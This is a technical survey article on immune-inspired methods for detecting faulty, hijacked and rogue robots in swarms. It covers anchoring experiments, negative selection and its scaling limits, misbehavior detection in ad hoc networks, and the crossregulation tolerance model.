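# Immune-inspired detection of faulty, hijacked and rogue robots in swarms

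## Robot swarms, the robots that harm them, and the immune comparison

A robot swarm is a group of many fairly simple robots that coordinate through local sensing and short-range messages, with no central controller. Engineers took the idea from ants and other social insects and hope to use swarms for environmental monitoring, mine clearance, construction, and search and rescue. Immune-inspired detection is a family of methods that robots in a swarm use to detect when one of them has broken down or is working against the rest. The methods borrow from the vertebrate immune system, which similarly protects a body of many cells without any single cell directing the work.

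A common definition of a robot swarm comes from the roboticist Erol Şahin, and *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) repeats his criteria. The robots are autonomous and numerous, and they are all alike or fall into a few groups of identical machines. Each robot senses and communicates only over a short distance and is poor at the task on its own. The short range means that no robot can check all the others. But because the robots are alike, each can serve as a standard of comparison for its neighbours. The crossregulation detector depends on this likeness because it treats whatever most robots do as normal.

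### Redundancy and its limits

People expect swarms to survive failures because the robots are redundant. If the robots are interchangeable and none of them directs the others, losing a few should slow the group but have little other effect. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo modelled an early detector of failed robots on fireflies flashing in step. In *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, they remark that robustness had often been a central argument for using many robots, but that few people had studied it.

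In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) made the same complaint and tried to address it. They found that "robust" could mean at least five things: the swarm has no single point of failure, its robots are simple and therefore reliable, it copes with noise, it copes with robots that stop working, and it copes with robots that fail in ways that thwart the task. Their test was a failure mode and effect analysis, a standard exercise in which engineers list every fault a part can have and work out how each would affect the whole system.

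Their swarm had to find a beacon and surround it. Each robot regularly broadcast its own identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot lost contact with a neighbour, it checked how many of its remaining neighbours could still hear the lost one. If the number was too low (the threshold was typically two or three), the robot turned around, assuming it was leaving the swarm. Robots that could see the beacon used a stricter rule, and this difference made the whole swarm drift towards the beacon.

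Winfield and Nembrini assessed the effects of six faults on five behaviours of this swarm, thirty combinations in all. Fifteen had no effect and nine had minor effects. The six serious ones all involved a robot that could not travel but was otherwise working, either because its motors had failed or, less probably, because its control software had left it standing or turning on the spot. Total failure of a robot did the least harm to the swarm, because a robot with no power stops broadcasting and the others drive around it. A robot with dead motors anchors the swarm because it keeps broadcasting, so its neighbours still treat it as a member and turn back whenever they are about to lose contact with it.

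Winfield and Nembrini concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, with the important exception of partly failed robots. Their result is often remembered as refuting swarm robustness, which is too strong. Their analysis was qualitative and considered faults in only a small number of robots, conservatively under 5% of the swarm. Stronger evidence against swarm robustness came later, from real robots.

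### The anchoring experiments

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), ran ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots, towards an infrared beacon. Each robot flashed infrared light and sensed the flashes of the others. A robot that came too close to another turned away. If 2.5 seconds passed without such a turn, the robot steered towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimated from the direction of the flashes around it. Robots with a clear view of the beacon kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this difference moved the swarm towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. No robot could sense the beacon's direction, and the swarm needed at least five robots to move towards it.

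Bjerknes and Winfield compared three kinds of failure. Total power failure turned a robot into an obstacle. Failure of the infrared sensors could make a robot wander off, though this was unlikely with eight sensors per robot. In the trials, sensor faults slowed the swarm but did not stop it. Failure of the motors alone was by far the worst, because the stranded robot kept flashing. Millard (2016) explains in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that its neighbours included those flashes when they estimated the centre of the swarm. They therefore kept steering back towards a robot that could not follow them. The swarm escaped only when its attraction to the beacon overcame its attraction to the broken robot, and it sometimes left a healthy robot behind, circling the broken one.

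Bjerknes and Winfield measured harm as the time from the failure until the last robot of the moving group got clear. They call this escape "self-repair", although the swarm leaves the broken robot behind without repairing it. They made ten runs of each kind.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a failed robot that causes no delay | 328 | 174 |
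| One robot, total failure | 387 | 132 |
| Two robots, total failure | 453 | 172 |
| One robot, motors only | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 | not given; the swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs |

The runs vary so much that the extra minute one totally failed robot adds is hard to distinguish from chance. But one robot with dead motors more than doubles the time, and with two the swarm fails in four runs out of ten.

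An ordinary flat battery causes the anchoring failure before it causes the harmless total failure one would expect. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) let four e-pucks drive until their wheels stopped for lack of power, and found that their lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. Their remedy was to have other robots contain the failed one and recharge it.

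One might still hope that a bigger swarm would shrug off such losses. Bjerknes and Winfield tested the hope with a k-out-of-N model, which describes a system of N parts that works as long as at least k of them do. If M is the mean time before a robot fails, the chance that a given robot still works after time t is p = e^(−t/M), and the chance that the swarm still works is

R = Σ (N choose i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(N − i), summed from i = k to i = N.

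The eight-hour value for M comes from a two-year record of thirteen mobile robots. With ten robots and k = 5, reliability begins to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes.

That simple version leaves out anchoring. To include it, they needed to know how the time to get clear depends on swarm size. In their swarm, speed falls as robots are added, v = C/√N, while the diameter grows, d = D√N, where C and D are constants. The failed robot may be anywhere in the group, so on average the swarm must move half its diameter to leave it behind. This takes a time of d/2v = (D/2C) · N, so a swarm twice as large needs twice as long. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot. They also raised k to nine tenths of N, because the ten-robot swarm always got clear of one robot with dead motors but often failed to get clear of two.

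A swarm of forty robots needs 40 × 87.9 seconds, just under an hour, to escape an anchor. Each robot has about an 11.5% chance of failing in that time, so the expected number of new failures is between four and five, and the model allows four. Reliability is therefore about 0.5, compared with about 0.9 for twenty robots. Better hardware that tripled M to 24 hours would raise the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 from twenty to seventy, but in a large enough swarm, failures will still arrive faster than the swarm can escape them.

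The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the model assumes the worst case, in which every failure disables a robot's motors but leaves its signalling working, and because it applies a tolerance measured on ten robots to swarms of a hundred. The trend is better supported, at least for tasks that depend on robots interacting. If each robot could do the job alone and the others only speed it up, a robot with failed motors would hold the others back much less. Bjerknes and Winfield accept this limit and reasonably reply that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust by default.

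They concluded that large self-organising systems need an active way of dealing with "failed or rogue units, i.e. an immune response". However, every bad robot in their trials was a normal machine in which they had induced a fault, and none worked against the swarm on anyone's behalf. The extension from broken robots to hostile ones came from the biological comparison rather than from the experiments.

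### Faulty, compromised, rogue and Byzantine robots

A faulty robot misbehaves because its hardware or software has failed without anyone intending it. A compromised (or hijacked) robot belongs to the swarm, but an attacker controls it or has altered it. A rogue robot works against the swarm's task, whether because an attacker hijacked it, someone smuggled it in, or its programmers made a mistake. A Byzantine robot may behave or report in any way, through fault or malice. These labels overlap because "faulty" and "compromised" describe why a robot misbehaves, "rogue" describes whether it works against the task, and "Byzantine" describes how little the designer assumes about it.

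Faulty and compromised robots often look the same from outside. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Swarm Oracle* that a robot that sends no observations because its wheels are broken looks just like one that has stopped on purpose, and that a false reading from a dirty sensor looks just like a deliberately false one.

A robot with a corrupted map falls between faulty and rogue. Its motors, sensors and program may all work as designed, yet it leads the robots that follow it to the wrong place. If a memory error corrupted the map, the robot is faulty, though it affects the swarm as a rogue would. If an attacker edited the map, the robot is compromised, even if it takes the same wrong path. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalastchi and Kalech, 2019) describes a closely related case, in which a navigation fault in the drone leading a formation can make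 the entire formation fail its mission.

A robot can be compromised or rogue without being both. An attacker who has taken over a robot only to listen in may let it do its work perfectly, so the robot is compromised but not yet rogue. The opposite case arises in what *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) calls open swarms, which robots may join and leave during operation. A hostile robot can join such a swarm without anyone having hijacked it.

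A faulty robot can behave like a Byzantine one. A loose connector, for example, could make a robot report a different position to each neighbour. A scheme designed for faulty robots that are consistently wrong will handle this badly, so its designer would have to plan for Byzantine robots even without an attacker.

Authors disagree on what "Byzantine" means. Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, separate fault detection from the detection of Byzantine threats, which they attribute to adversarial robots rather than malfunctioning ones. They cite *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a security paper on how compromised robots disrupt a group. Zakir and colleagues use "Byzantine" for both faulty and malicious robots, as do Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) in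 *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) refers to attackers, but allows them to differ arbitrarily in both physical action and communication.

There is a good argument for using one term for both faults and attacks, since a defence that cannot tell them apart should not depend on doing so. The drawback is that the shared term hides a difference that Pacheco and colleagues themselves acknowledge: malicious robots, unlike robots with broken motors, can coordinate and time their attacks to exploit faults elsewhere in the swarm. A detector that works well against faults may therefore be untested against attackers.

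### Self-checks and neighbours' checks

A robot can look for faults in itself (endogenous detection) or in other robots (exogenous detection). A robot checking itself has better information, because it can compare the commands it sends to its wheels with its own sensor readings. But self-checking fails when the fault affects the robot's ability to check itself or report the result. A robot whose software has frozen, for example, cannot report the fault. Carminati and colleagues describe a robot with broken motors and broken speed sensors that registers itself as moving while it stands still, and so passes its own test. Hijacking makes this weakness worse, because the hijacker controls what the robot reports about its own health.

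Neighbours avoid that problem but face others. O'Keeffe and colleagues give the example of a motionless robot beside a wall. Its sensors may have failed, causing it to drive into the wall, or its motors may have failed when it happened to be there, and an observer can hardly tell which. Some faults have no effect on behaviour. Carminati and colleagues simulated robots that spread out at random, a task that does not use the range-and-bearing sensor, and a robot with that sensor broken behaved exactly like the rest. Gradual faults make it even harder to separate faulty robots from healthy ones, and *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) stresses that many faults develop this way.

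O'Keeffe and colleagues propose that each robot and its neighbours both describe the robot's behaviour, and that a lasting disagreement between them counts as a sign of a fault. This works well when no robots are hostile, but if some neighbours are, an attacker can falsify their descriptions and votes.

### The immune comparison

An artificial immune system is an algorithm modelled on part of the vertebrate immune system. In immunology, "self" means whatever belongs to the protected body, and "non-self" means everything else. An antigen is a molecule, or a piece of one, that immune cells can recognise. Antibodies are proteins that bind to particular antigens. T cells are white blood cells that carry receptors for antigens on their surface. Effector T cells attack or help other cells to attack, while regulatory T cells restrain the attack. In the robot versions, a behavioural signature usually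 takes the place of the antigen. The signature is a short string or vector of numbers that describes what a robot has been doing.

The body makes its receptors largely at random. This lets it recognise germs it has never encountered, but some receptors inevitably fit the body's own molecules. Tolerance means that the immune system does not attack such harmless targets. It arises partly because many self-reactive T cells die before they mature, and partly because regulatory T cells suppress others that survive. When tolerance fails, the immune system attacks healthy tissue, which is called autoimmunity. The counterpart in a swarm is a false positive, where the detector flags a normally behaving robot as abnormal.

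Immunologists also distinguish innate immunity, which is inherited, quick and limited in range, from adaptive immunity, which is slower and learns during life. Millard likens innate immunity to fault responses that engineers program in advance, and adaptive immunity to an ability to handle unforeseen failures. Adaptive immunity also has memory. Cells that recognise an invader multiply, and most die once it is gone, but a small population of the most effective ones remains and responds faster if the same invader returns. O'Keeffe and colleagues want the same for swarms, so that they only have to work out a robot fault from scratch once.

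The comparison extends beyond detection. The immunologist Irun Cohen describes the immune system as a maintenance system with three capacities: recognition, which tells what is right from what is wrong; cognition, which interprets the signs and decides what to do; and action, which carries out the decision. Millard, and later O'Keeffe and colleagues, match these to the steps engineers follow in handling faults. Recognition corresponds to fault detection, cognition to diagnosis (finding the cause of the fault), and action to recovery, for instance by repairing or removing the robot.

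The middle pair, diagnosis and cognition, fits least well. A diagnosis names a cause, whereas Cohen's cognition also includes weighing results and choosing what to do, and a body can clear an infection without producing anything like a named cause. A body can also sacrifice large numbers of cells and grow new ones, but the swarm of ten e-pucks needed at least five working robots to move towards the beacon at all, and a swarm in a place that people cannot reach gets no replacements. An overactive immune response is therefore probably more serious for a small swarm than the comparison with a body suggests.

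### Counting hits and false alarms

Judging a detector means comparing its verdicts with the truth. Suppose one robot in a swarm of twenty is faulty, and a detector gives a hundred verdicts on each robot. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged as abnormal | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal robots | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

The true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of abnormal cases that the detector flags, here 90/100 or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags by mistake, here 95/1,900 or 0.05. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 90/185, or about 0.49, even though the other two rates look good. Normal robots outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces 95 false alarms, more than the 90 correct flags. If a paper reports only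 the first two rates, readers have to work out the precision from the proportion of faulty robots.

The F-score combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and the detector in the table scores 0.63. Carminati and colleagues chose β = 2 because the main purpose is to find faults, but a much larger value would make false alarms almost irrelevant. With β = 2 the same detector scores 0.77, even though slightly more than half of its alarms are false.

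## Normal as a stored picture of self: negative selection

A detector needs a description of normal behaviour before it can identify abnormal behaviour. In the oldest immune-inspired method, engineers record in advance how a system behaves while nothing is wrong, store the record as "self", and treat any departure from it as suspect. The method is modelled on negative selection, the process in which T cells that react to the body's own molecules die in the thymus before they mature.

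Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned negative selection into an algorithm for detecting when a virus has altered a file. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls their work the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

### The algorithm

1. Collect self. The program cuts the data it has to protect into strings of equal length.
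2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Delete every random string that matches a self string. The survivors are the detectors.
4. Monitor. The program keeps comparing the data with the detectors. No detector matched self at the start, so any match now means that something has changed.

Two random strings of any useful length almost never agree in every position, so Forrest and colleagues accept a partial match. A detector matches a string if the two agree in at least r contiguous positions. With r = 4, for example, 110101 matches 010100, because they agree from the second position to the fifth. For strings of length l over an alphabet of m symbols, the probability that two random strings match is

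P ≈ m^(−r) · [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1].

The run of agreement can begin at the first position, with probability m^(−r). It can also begin at any of the l − r later positions, but there it must follow a disagreement, which has probability (m − 1)/m.

One detector misses a random abnormal string with probability 1 − P. If the detectors are independent, N of them all miss it with probability F = (1 − P)^N, which is close to e^(−PN). The number of detectors needed for a chosen miss rate F is therefore

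N ≈ −ln(F)/P.

The size of self does not appear in this formula, so in principle a fixed number of detectors can protect any amount of data. But a larger self makes the detectors harder to generate. A random string matches none of S self strings with probability (1 − P)^S, so the number of strings the program has to try to get N detectors, about N/(1 − P)^S, grows exponentially with S.

Forrest and colleagues checked the formulas on random 32-bit strings with r = 8, where P is about 0.05 and 46 detectors should miss roughly one change in ten. Increasing the number of protected self strings from 8 to 128 raised the average number of random candidates needed from 69 to nearly 35,000, and the miss rate from about 9% to about 16%. Against a real virus that infected a small DOS program, ten detectors with r = 9 caught the infection in all 100 trials, because the virus altered many strings at once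 and a single match is enough. Changing one instruction in another program left far less to find, and 50 detectors detected the change 38% of the time, while 100 detected it 76% of the time.

### A six-bit example, and the strings no detector can cover

Suppose a robot describes each neighbour by six yes-or-no answers, so a behavioural signature is six bits long, and let r = 4. The formula gives P = (1/16) · (2 · ½ + 1) = 0.125. Counting confirms this, since each signature matches 8 of the 64 possible ones. For a miss rate of 10%, N ≈ 2.303/0.125 = 18.4, so the robot needs about 19 detectors.

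In this example, the first bit records whether the neighbour is carrying an object, and the last two record whether it is moving and whether it is heading for the collection point. Self contains two signatures: 010100, an empty robot standing still, and 110111, a loaded robot driving to the collection point. The formula gives a random string a probability of 0.875², or about 0.77, of surviving both comparisons, so the robot must try about 25 strings to get its 19 detectors.

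These figures are only approximate because the space is so small. The true survival rate is 52 out of 64, or 0.81, because four strings match both self signatures and the formula counts them twice. With twenty self signatures, the formula predicts that only about 4 of the 64 strings would survive, too few to provide 19 different detectors. D’haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997) explain in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection* that, in general, as self grows, there are fewer valid detectors, they overlap more, and they miss more than the formula predicts.

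They also found abnormal strings that no valid detector can match, which they call holes. The two self signatures above share the bits 101 in positions two to four. Swapping their last two bits produces 110100 and 010111. Every run of four bits in 110100 also appears, in the same place, in one of the self signatures, so any detector that matched 110100 would also match self, and the algorithm would have deleted it. But 110100 describes a robot that has picked up an object and stopped, which is the sort of fault a swarm needs to catch. Even with all 52 valid detectors, the robot would miss this signature and 010111.

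Spreading the work over many robots does not remove the holes. Forrest and colleagues had emphasized distribution because k sites with independent detectors all miss a random change with probability only F^k. But as D'haeseleer and colleagues point out, sites that use the same matching rule have the same holes. They suggest varying r from one detector to the next, or having each machine shuffle the bits in its own fixed order before matching, so different machines have different holes. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On Permutation Masks in Hamming Negative Selection*, object that random shuffling also destroys the meaning of the data. It breaks up the regions where normal strings lie close together, and the detectors end up scattered across the space instead of surrounding self.

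Closing every hole would be a mistake, because no recording contains every normal behaviour. Some unrecorded strings should pass, and Stibor, Timmis and Eckert argue in *Generalization Regions in Hamming Negative Selection* that the holes let them through. In one test, they drew 1,000 normal points from an ellipse, coded each as two eight-bit coordinates, and used a close relative of the contiguous-bits rule with a window of r bits. With r below 8, any holes fell outside the ellipse, where they would hide abnormal points. With r from 8 to 11, the holes fell inside it, as they should, and r = 10 worked best. Above 11, the detectors covered the normal region itself. A window shorter than eight bits cuts a coordinate in two, so r has to suit what the bits mean. A robot's signature might combine a finely measured speed with a coarse count of neighbours, and a single r may not suit both.

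### The objections on scaling and coverage

A stored file is an easy case because it hardly changes. Network traffic is more like a robot's behaviour, and negative selection did badly on it. In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), Kim and Bentley described individual network connections in much more detail than earlier users of the method had. Generating 1,000 detectors took about 20 hours. The detectors flagged less than 16% of the connections in each of five sets of intrusions, and wrongly flagged 12.6% of previously unseen normal connections. Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80% of intrusions would require 643,775,165 detectors and 1,429 years on the same computer.

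Faster computers have weakened the objection about computing time, but the false alarms are a more serious problem. When Kim and Bentley increased the number of detectors from 100 to 1,000, the detection rate on one intrusion set rose from 9.5% to 14.2%, while the false alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 12.6%. Adding more detectors of the same kind would probably have raised both rates further.

One defence of the method was that D'haeseleer and colleagues had already found a way to construct detectors directly, in time proportional to the size of self when l and r are fixed. Kim and Bentley answered that this shortcut depends on the contiguous-bits rule, which compares only neighbouring bits, while signs of an intrusion often lie in relations between distant features. The shortcut also needs a lot of computation for some choices of l and r. *Phase Transition and the Computational Complexity of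 Generating r-contiguous Detectors* (Stibor, 2007) showed that finding such detectors can be rewritten as a Boolean satisfiability problem, a standard kind of hard logical puzzle, and that some combinations of self size, l and r are much harder than others.

The other reply was to keep self small by describing each connection only by its two addresses and its port number. Steven Hofmeyr and Forrest had reported promising results with this method on a local network. Kim and Bentley accepted those results but pointed out that such a limited description cannot reveal an attack carried out inside an ordinary connection.

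Later researchers represented behaviour as points in a space of real numbers instead of bit strings, and used spheres as detectors. Each sphere grows from a random centre until it touches a normal example. In *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) tested this method on a public dataset of network connections with 41 features each. At their best setting, the spheres caught 2.7% of attacks on average, with no false alarms. A simple rule that stored every normal example and flagged anything not almost identical to one of them caught every attack, also with no false alarms.

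The comparison favours the plain rule, because Stibor and colleagues tested on the same normal connections they had trained on, and a rule that stores those connections cannot raise a false alarm on them. The spheres' failure is still real. The program usually stopped after making one or two spheres, because it estimated that they covered 99% of the space. In 41 dimensions, one huge sphere can contain nearly every randomly chosen point and still miss the attacks, which probably lie close to normal traffic.

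Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, concluded that the bit-string version was "not appropriate and not applicable" for detecting network intrusions. Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, extended this conclusion to anomaly detection in general. Much of the scaling objection does not apply to robots with short signatures, because negative selection takes the least computation there, but these robots also have the least use for it. A robot with six-bit signatures could keep a table of the 64 possibilities and mark those it has seen, which leaves no holes and needs no random detectors.

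### Misbehaving nodes in mobile networks

Kim and Bentley proposed keeping negative selection, but only as a filter that removes harmful detectors, and using clonal selection to search for good ones. In clonal selection in the body, immune cells that recognise an invader multiply with small mutations, so that some of the copies recognise it better.

Two studies applied this approach to mobile ad hoc networks, in which radios carried by people or vehicles pass on one another's messages without fixed infrastructure. Each radio, or node, depends on its neighbours to relay traffic, much as a swarm robot does. A node may fail to relay because it is broken, its owner altered the software to save battery power, or someone wants to bring the network down. Le Boudec and Sarafijanović (2003), in *An Artificial Immune System Approach to Misbehavior Detection in Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks*, used negative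 selection alone. Sarafijanović and Le Boudec (2005), in *An Artificial Immune System Approach With Secondary Response for Misbehavior Detection*, added clonal selection.

In both studies an antigen is a summary of what one neighbour did during a ten-second interval. The observing node counts four things:

- requests for a route that the neighbour received
- such requests that it then forwarded or answered
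- data packets that it received for someone else
- such packets that it then passed on

It sorts each of the four counts into one of ten bands and records the band as a single 1 among ten bits. An antigen is therefore 40 bits long with four 1s, and only 10,000 different antigens are possible, which avoids the scaling problem. In a node that relays properly, the first and second counts rise together, as do the third and fourth, so a node that drops traffic produces unusual combinations.

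Detectors are random 40-bit strings with any number of 1s. A detector matches an antigen if it has a 1 everywhere the antigen has a 1. To learn self, the nodes first run in a protected network where every node behaves well. Each node then discards the detectors that match anything it observed there.

One match only makes a neighbour suspicious for that interval. The observer classifies it as misbehaving when the share of suspicious intervals is too high to be chance. After n intervals, M of them suspicious, the test in the 2003 study is

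M/n > θ + ξ · √(θ(1 − θ)/n),

where θ is the share of false matches that the designers tolerate in a good node, and ξ depends on how rarely they are willing to accuse one wrongly. With their settings of θ = 0.08 and ξ = 2.33, the threshold after 25 intervals is 0.206, so six suspicious intervals convict a node and five do not.

Le Boudec and Sarafijanović simulated 40 nodes, one of which sometimes failed to relay packets. False matches fell steeply as the nodes collected more examples of self, then levelled off once they had about 40. If the bad node misbehaved on at least a tenth of packets, the detectors could tell it from good nodes in more than 90% of intervals. Detection dropped somewhat when the node misbehaved nearly all the time, because a node that relays nothing gives its neighbours little to observe.

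In the 2005 study, five of the 40 nodes misbehaved, by default 60% of the time. When a node classifies a neighbour as misbehaving, it copies the 15% of its detectors that have matched most often and flips each bit of the copies with probability 0.1. It discards any copy that matches self, tries again until one passes, and replaces its worst detectors with the new ones. Every misbehaving node was eventually detected, and the share of good nodes wrongly classified as misbehaving stayed between 0.001 and 0.003, which implies a precision of about 98% or better. When the same misbehaviour came back, the adapted detectors recognised it three to four times faster, which is useful if a network readmits punished nodes and some misbehave again.

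The false-positive rate was still ten to thirty times the designers' target of 0.0001. The 2003 study had also exceeded its stricter targets, and Le Boudec and Sarafijanović suspected that this was because the test treats successive intervals as independent, when a good node that looks odd in one interval may well look odd in the next. Robots that watch the same neighbour for minutes at a time would face the same problem.

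Both studies used only simulations. The bad nodes dropped traffic at random and never changed their behaviour to avoid detection, so the results apply better to broken or selfish nodes than to a capable attacker.

Beghriche (2023), in *An Adaptive Secure and Efficient Bio-Inspired Routing Protocol*, applied the idea to drone networks. The protocol chooses efficient routes with a search method modelled on how penguins hunt, then uses an artificial immune system to find and isolate malicious drones on those routes. Beghriche argues that encryption drains a drone's limited energy and that systems in which nodes rate one another's trustworthiness react slowly and add traffic. This protocol, too, was evaluated in simulation. A stored picture of self is harder to keep accurate for drones than for slow-moving radios, because drones' neighbours change quickly and drones can join or leave in flight.

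### Measuring how common a behaviour was

Negative selection ignores how often a normal behaviour occurred. A signature that the robots produced once in training counts as much as one they produced a thousand times. Density estimation uses the frequencies. It places a small bump over each normal example and adds the bumps up, so the total is high where examples were common and low where they were rare. For n examples x₁ to xₙ of a single measurement, the estimate at x is

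p(x) = (1/nh) · Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and h is its width.

Suppose a robot's normal speeds in training were 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 centimetres a second, and h is 1. The estimated density is about 0.27 at a speed of 10, 0.06 at 13 and 0.01 at 14. With an alarm threshold of 0.02, the detector accepts 13 and flags 14.

The receptor density algorithm, by Nick Owens and colleagues, produces this kind of estimate using a model of the signalling inside a T cell. The designer places artificial receptors at points across the range of possible measurements. During training, each normal example stimulates the receptors near it, and they build up negative feedback, which damps their later responses. A new measurement also stimulates the receptors near it. If normal examples were rare in that area, the feedback is too weak to keep the response below a threshold,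 and the receptor raises an alarm.

This method needs no random detectors and has no holes of the kind that matching rules create. Stibor and colleagues had included ordinary density estimation in their comparison on network connections, and it combined high detection with few false alarms, though on the same overlapping data. It was slow because it compared each new connection with every stored one. Fixed receptors avoid that delay when there are few measurements, but a grid of them grows rapidly with each measurement added. Because the method relies on frequency, a healthy robot doing something necessary but rare, such as going to recharge, can fall below the threshold for normal.

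### When normal behaviour changes

All these methods assume that the stored picture stays accurate. Forrest and colleagues recommended theirs for fairly stable strings, and D'haeseleer and colleagues required an "accurate and stable description of self". Program files usually meet that condition, but a swarm does not if it spreads out to search and then gathers around what it has found. Every robot's behaviour changes although none is faulty, so detectors trained on the search may flag the whole swarm.

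Standing still among other robots is normal during gathering but may indicate a fault during the search. If engineers record both phases and store them together as self, no detector will flag this behavior in either phase. Separate pictures for each phase would solve this only if every robot could detect which phase it was in, and they would cover only the changes the engineers had foreseen.

Retraining in the field needs a period in which every robot is known to be sound. Sarafijanović and Le Boudec admit that such a protected period might be impossible in a real network, and that nodes joining later would need one too. If a hijacked robot were present while a swarm retrained, the system would record its behaviour as self. Hofmeyr and Forrest had a person confirm each alarm, which let their system learn about changes in self, but a swarm working out of reach has nobody to confirm alarms.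 Sarafijanović and Le Boudec suggest collecting new examples of self only while there are no signs of damage such as lost packets or delays, which works as long as misbehaviour causes immediate, visible harm.

The problem was still open in 2021, when *Adaptive Immunity for Software*, by Naqvi, Astekin and colleagues, listed among its research questions whether a detector can recognise anomalies in a system whose normal behaviour is changing. In the crossregulation model, robots learn what is normal from their neighbours while they work, instead of relying on a stored picture.

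## Normal as what most robots do: the crossregulation model

A robot using the crossregulation model observes how its neighbours behave and simulates a population of immune cells to determine which behaviours are common enough to accept. If the whole swarm changes task, the common behaviour changes too, so nobody has to retrain the detector.

The model comes from immunology, where it explains how the immune system tolerates the body's own tissue. Kalet León Monzón, Jorge Carneiro and others developed it, and Carneiro, León and colleagues (2007) reviewed the evidence for it in *When three is not a crowd*.

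### Why regulatory cells need effectors

The model has three types of cell. Antigen-presenting cells display antigens on their surface, and each has a few sites where T cells can bind (three in the robot versions). Effector and regulatory T cells compete for these sites. An effector multiplies after binding only if no regulatory cell occupies another site on the same presenting cell. A regulatory cell multiplies only if an effector occupies another site there. Both types of T cell die at a slow, constant rate, so those that find nothing to bind gradually disappear.

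The crossregulation model assumes that regulatory cells depend on the effector cells they suppress. *A Quantitative Approach to Dominant Tolerance* (León Monzón, 2002) compared several possible mechanisms with experiments in which researchers mixed T cells from tolerant and immune animals and transferred them to new hosts. The hosts became tolerant or immune depending on the mixture, so a model must allow two stable outcomes under the same conditions. If the two types of cell only compete for sites, one type always displaces the other. If regulatory cells also block the effectors' growth, there can be two outcomes, but the tolerant one contains no effectors, whereas researchers had recovered effectors from tolerant animals. Only models in which regulatory cells need effectors to grow gave two stable outcomes and kept effectors alive in the tolerant one. Laboratory cultures supported this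 dependence, since regulatory cells multiplied alongside the cells they suppress but not alone.

### Why scarce antigen leads to attack

Suppose there is only one antigen and every T cell recognises it. Let A be the density of presenting cells, so there are 3A sites. E and R are the densities of effector and regulatory cells, and e and r are the shares of all sites that each type occupies. The equations are then

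dE/dt = π_E · 3Ae · (1 − r)² − δE

dR/dt = π_R · 3Ar · [1 − (1 − e)²] − δR

where π_E and π_R are the rates at which the two types multiply and δ is their death rate. The term 3Ae is the density of bound effectors. Each of them has two other sites beside it, and (1 − r)² is the probability that neither holds a regulatory cell. Likewise, 1 − (1 − e)² is the probability that a bound regulatory cell has at least one effector beside it.

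In *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological*, Tarapore, Lima and colleagues (2015) set π_E to 10⁻³, π_R to 0.7 × 10⁻³ and δ to 10⁻⁶. They treat the number of bound cells as at equilibrium at each moment, because binding and release are much faster than growth and death. With their values, T cells of total density T = E + R occupy a share T/(1 + T) of the sites.

Without regulatory cells, the effectors stop growing when 1 + E = 3,000A. They die out if A is below 1/3,000, and otherwise settle at E = 3,000A − 1. A few regulatory cells added to this state dwindle, however much antigen there is, because the effectors are multiplying just fast enough to replace their dead, and regulatory cells multiply at only 70% of that rate even if every bound one has an effector beside it.

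Tolerance requires a balance in which effector and regulatory cells both replace the cells that die, which means that (1 − r)² must equal 0.7 · [1 − (1 − e)²]. This is possible only if T cells occupy at least about 70% of the sites. Regulatory cells reduce the total number of T cells by suppressing effectors. When antigen is scarce, too few T cells remain to fill that many sites, so the regulatory cells lose the effectors they depend on and die out. The effectors then recover, and the outcome is attack.

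With the 2015 values, the balance becomes possible once A reaches just under 0.003. Above that density, attack and tolerance are both stable, and the starting mixture determines which one the system reaches. Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues (2012) explain in *Clonal Expansion without Self-replicating Entities* that the system becomes tolerant if it starts with enough regulatory cells, but if it starts with too few, effectors crowd them out. The robot detectors start with equal numbers of both, so abundant antigen leads to tolerance.

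### From stationary objects to robot behaviour

In the model's first application to simulated agents, the agents classified objects instead of misbehaving robots. In *Environment classification in multiagent systems inspired by the adaptive immune system*, Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues (2012) let fifty agents wander among two kinds of stationary object, one ten times as common as the other. Each agent ran its own copy of the model and removed any object it did not tolerate. The agents removed most of the rare objects and almost none of the common ones, even when they misread a feature half the time.

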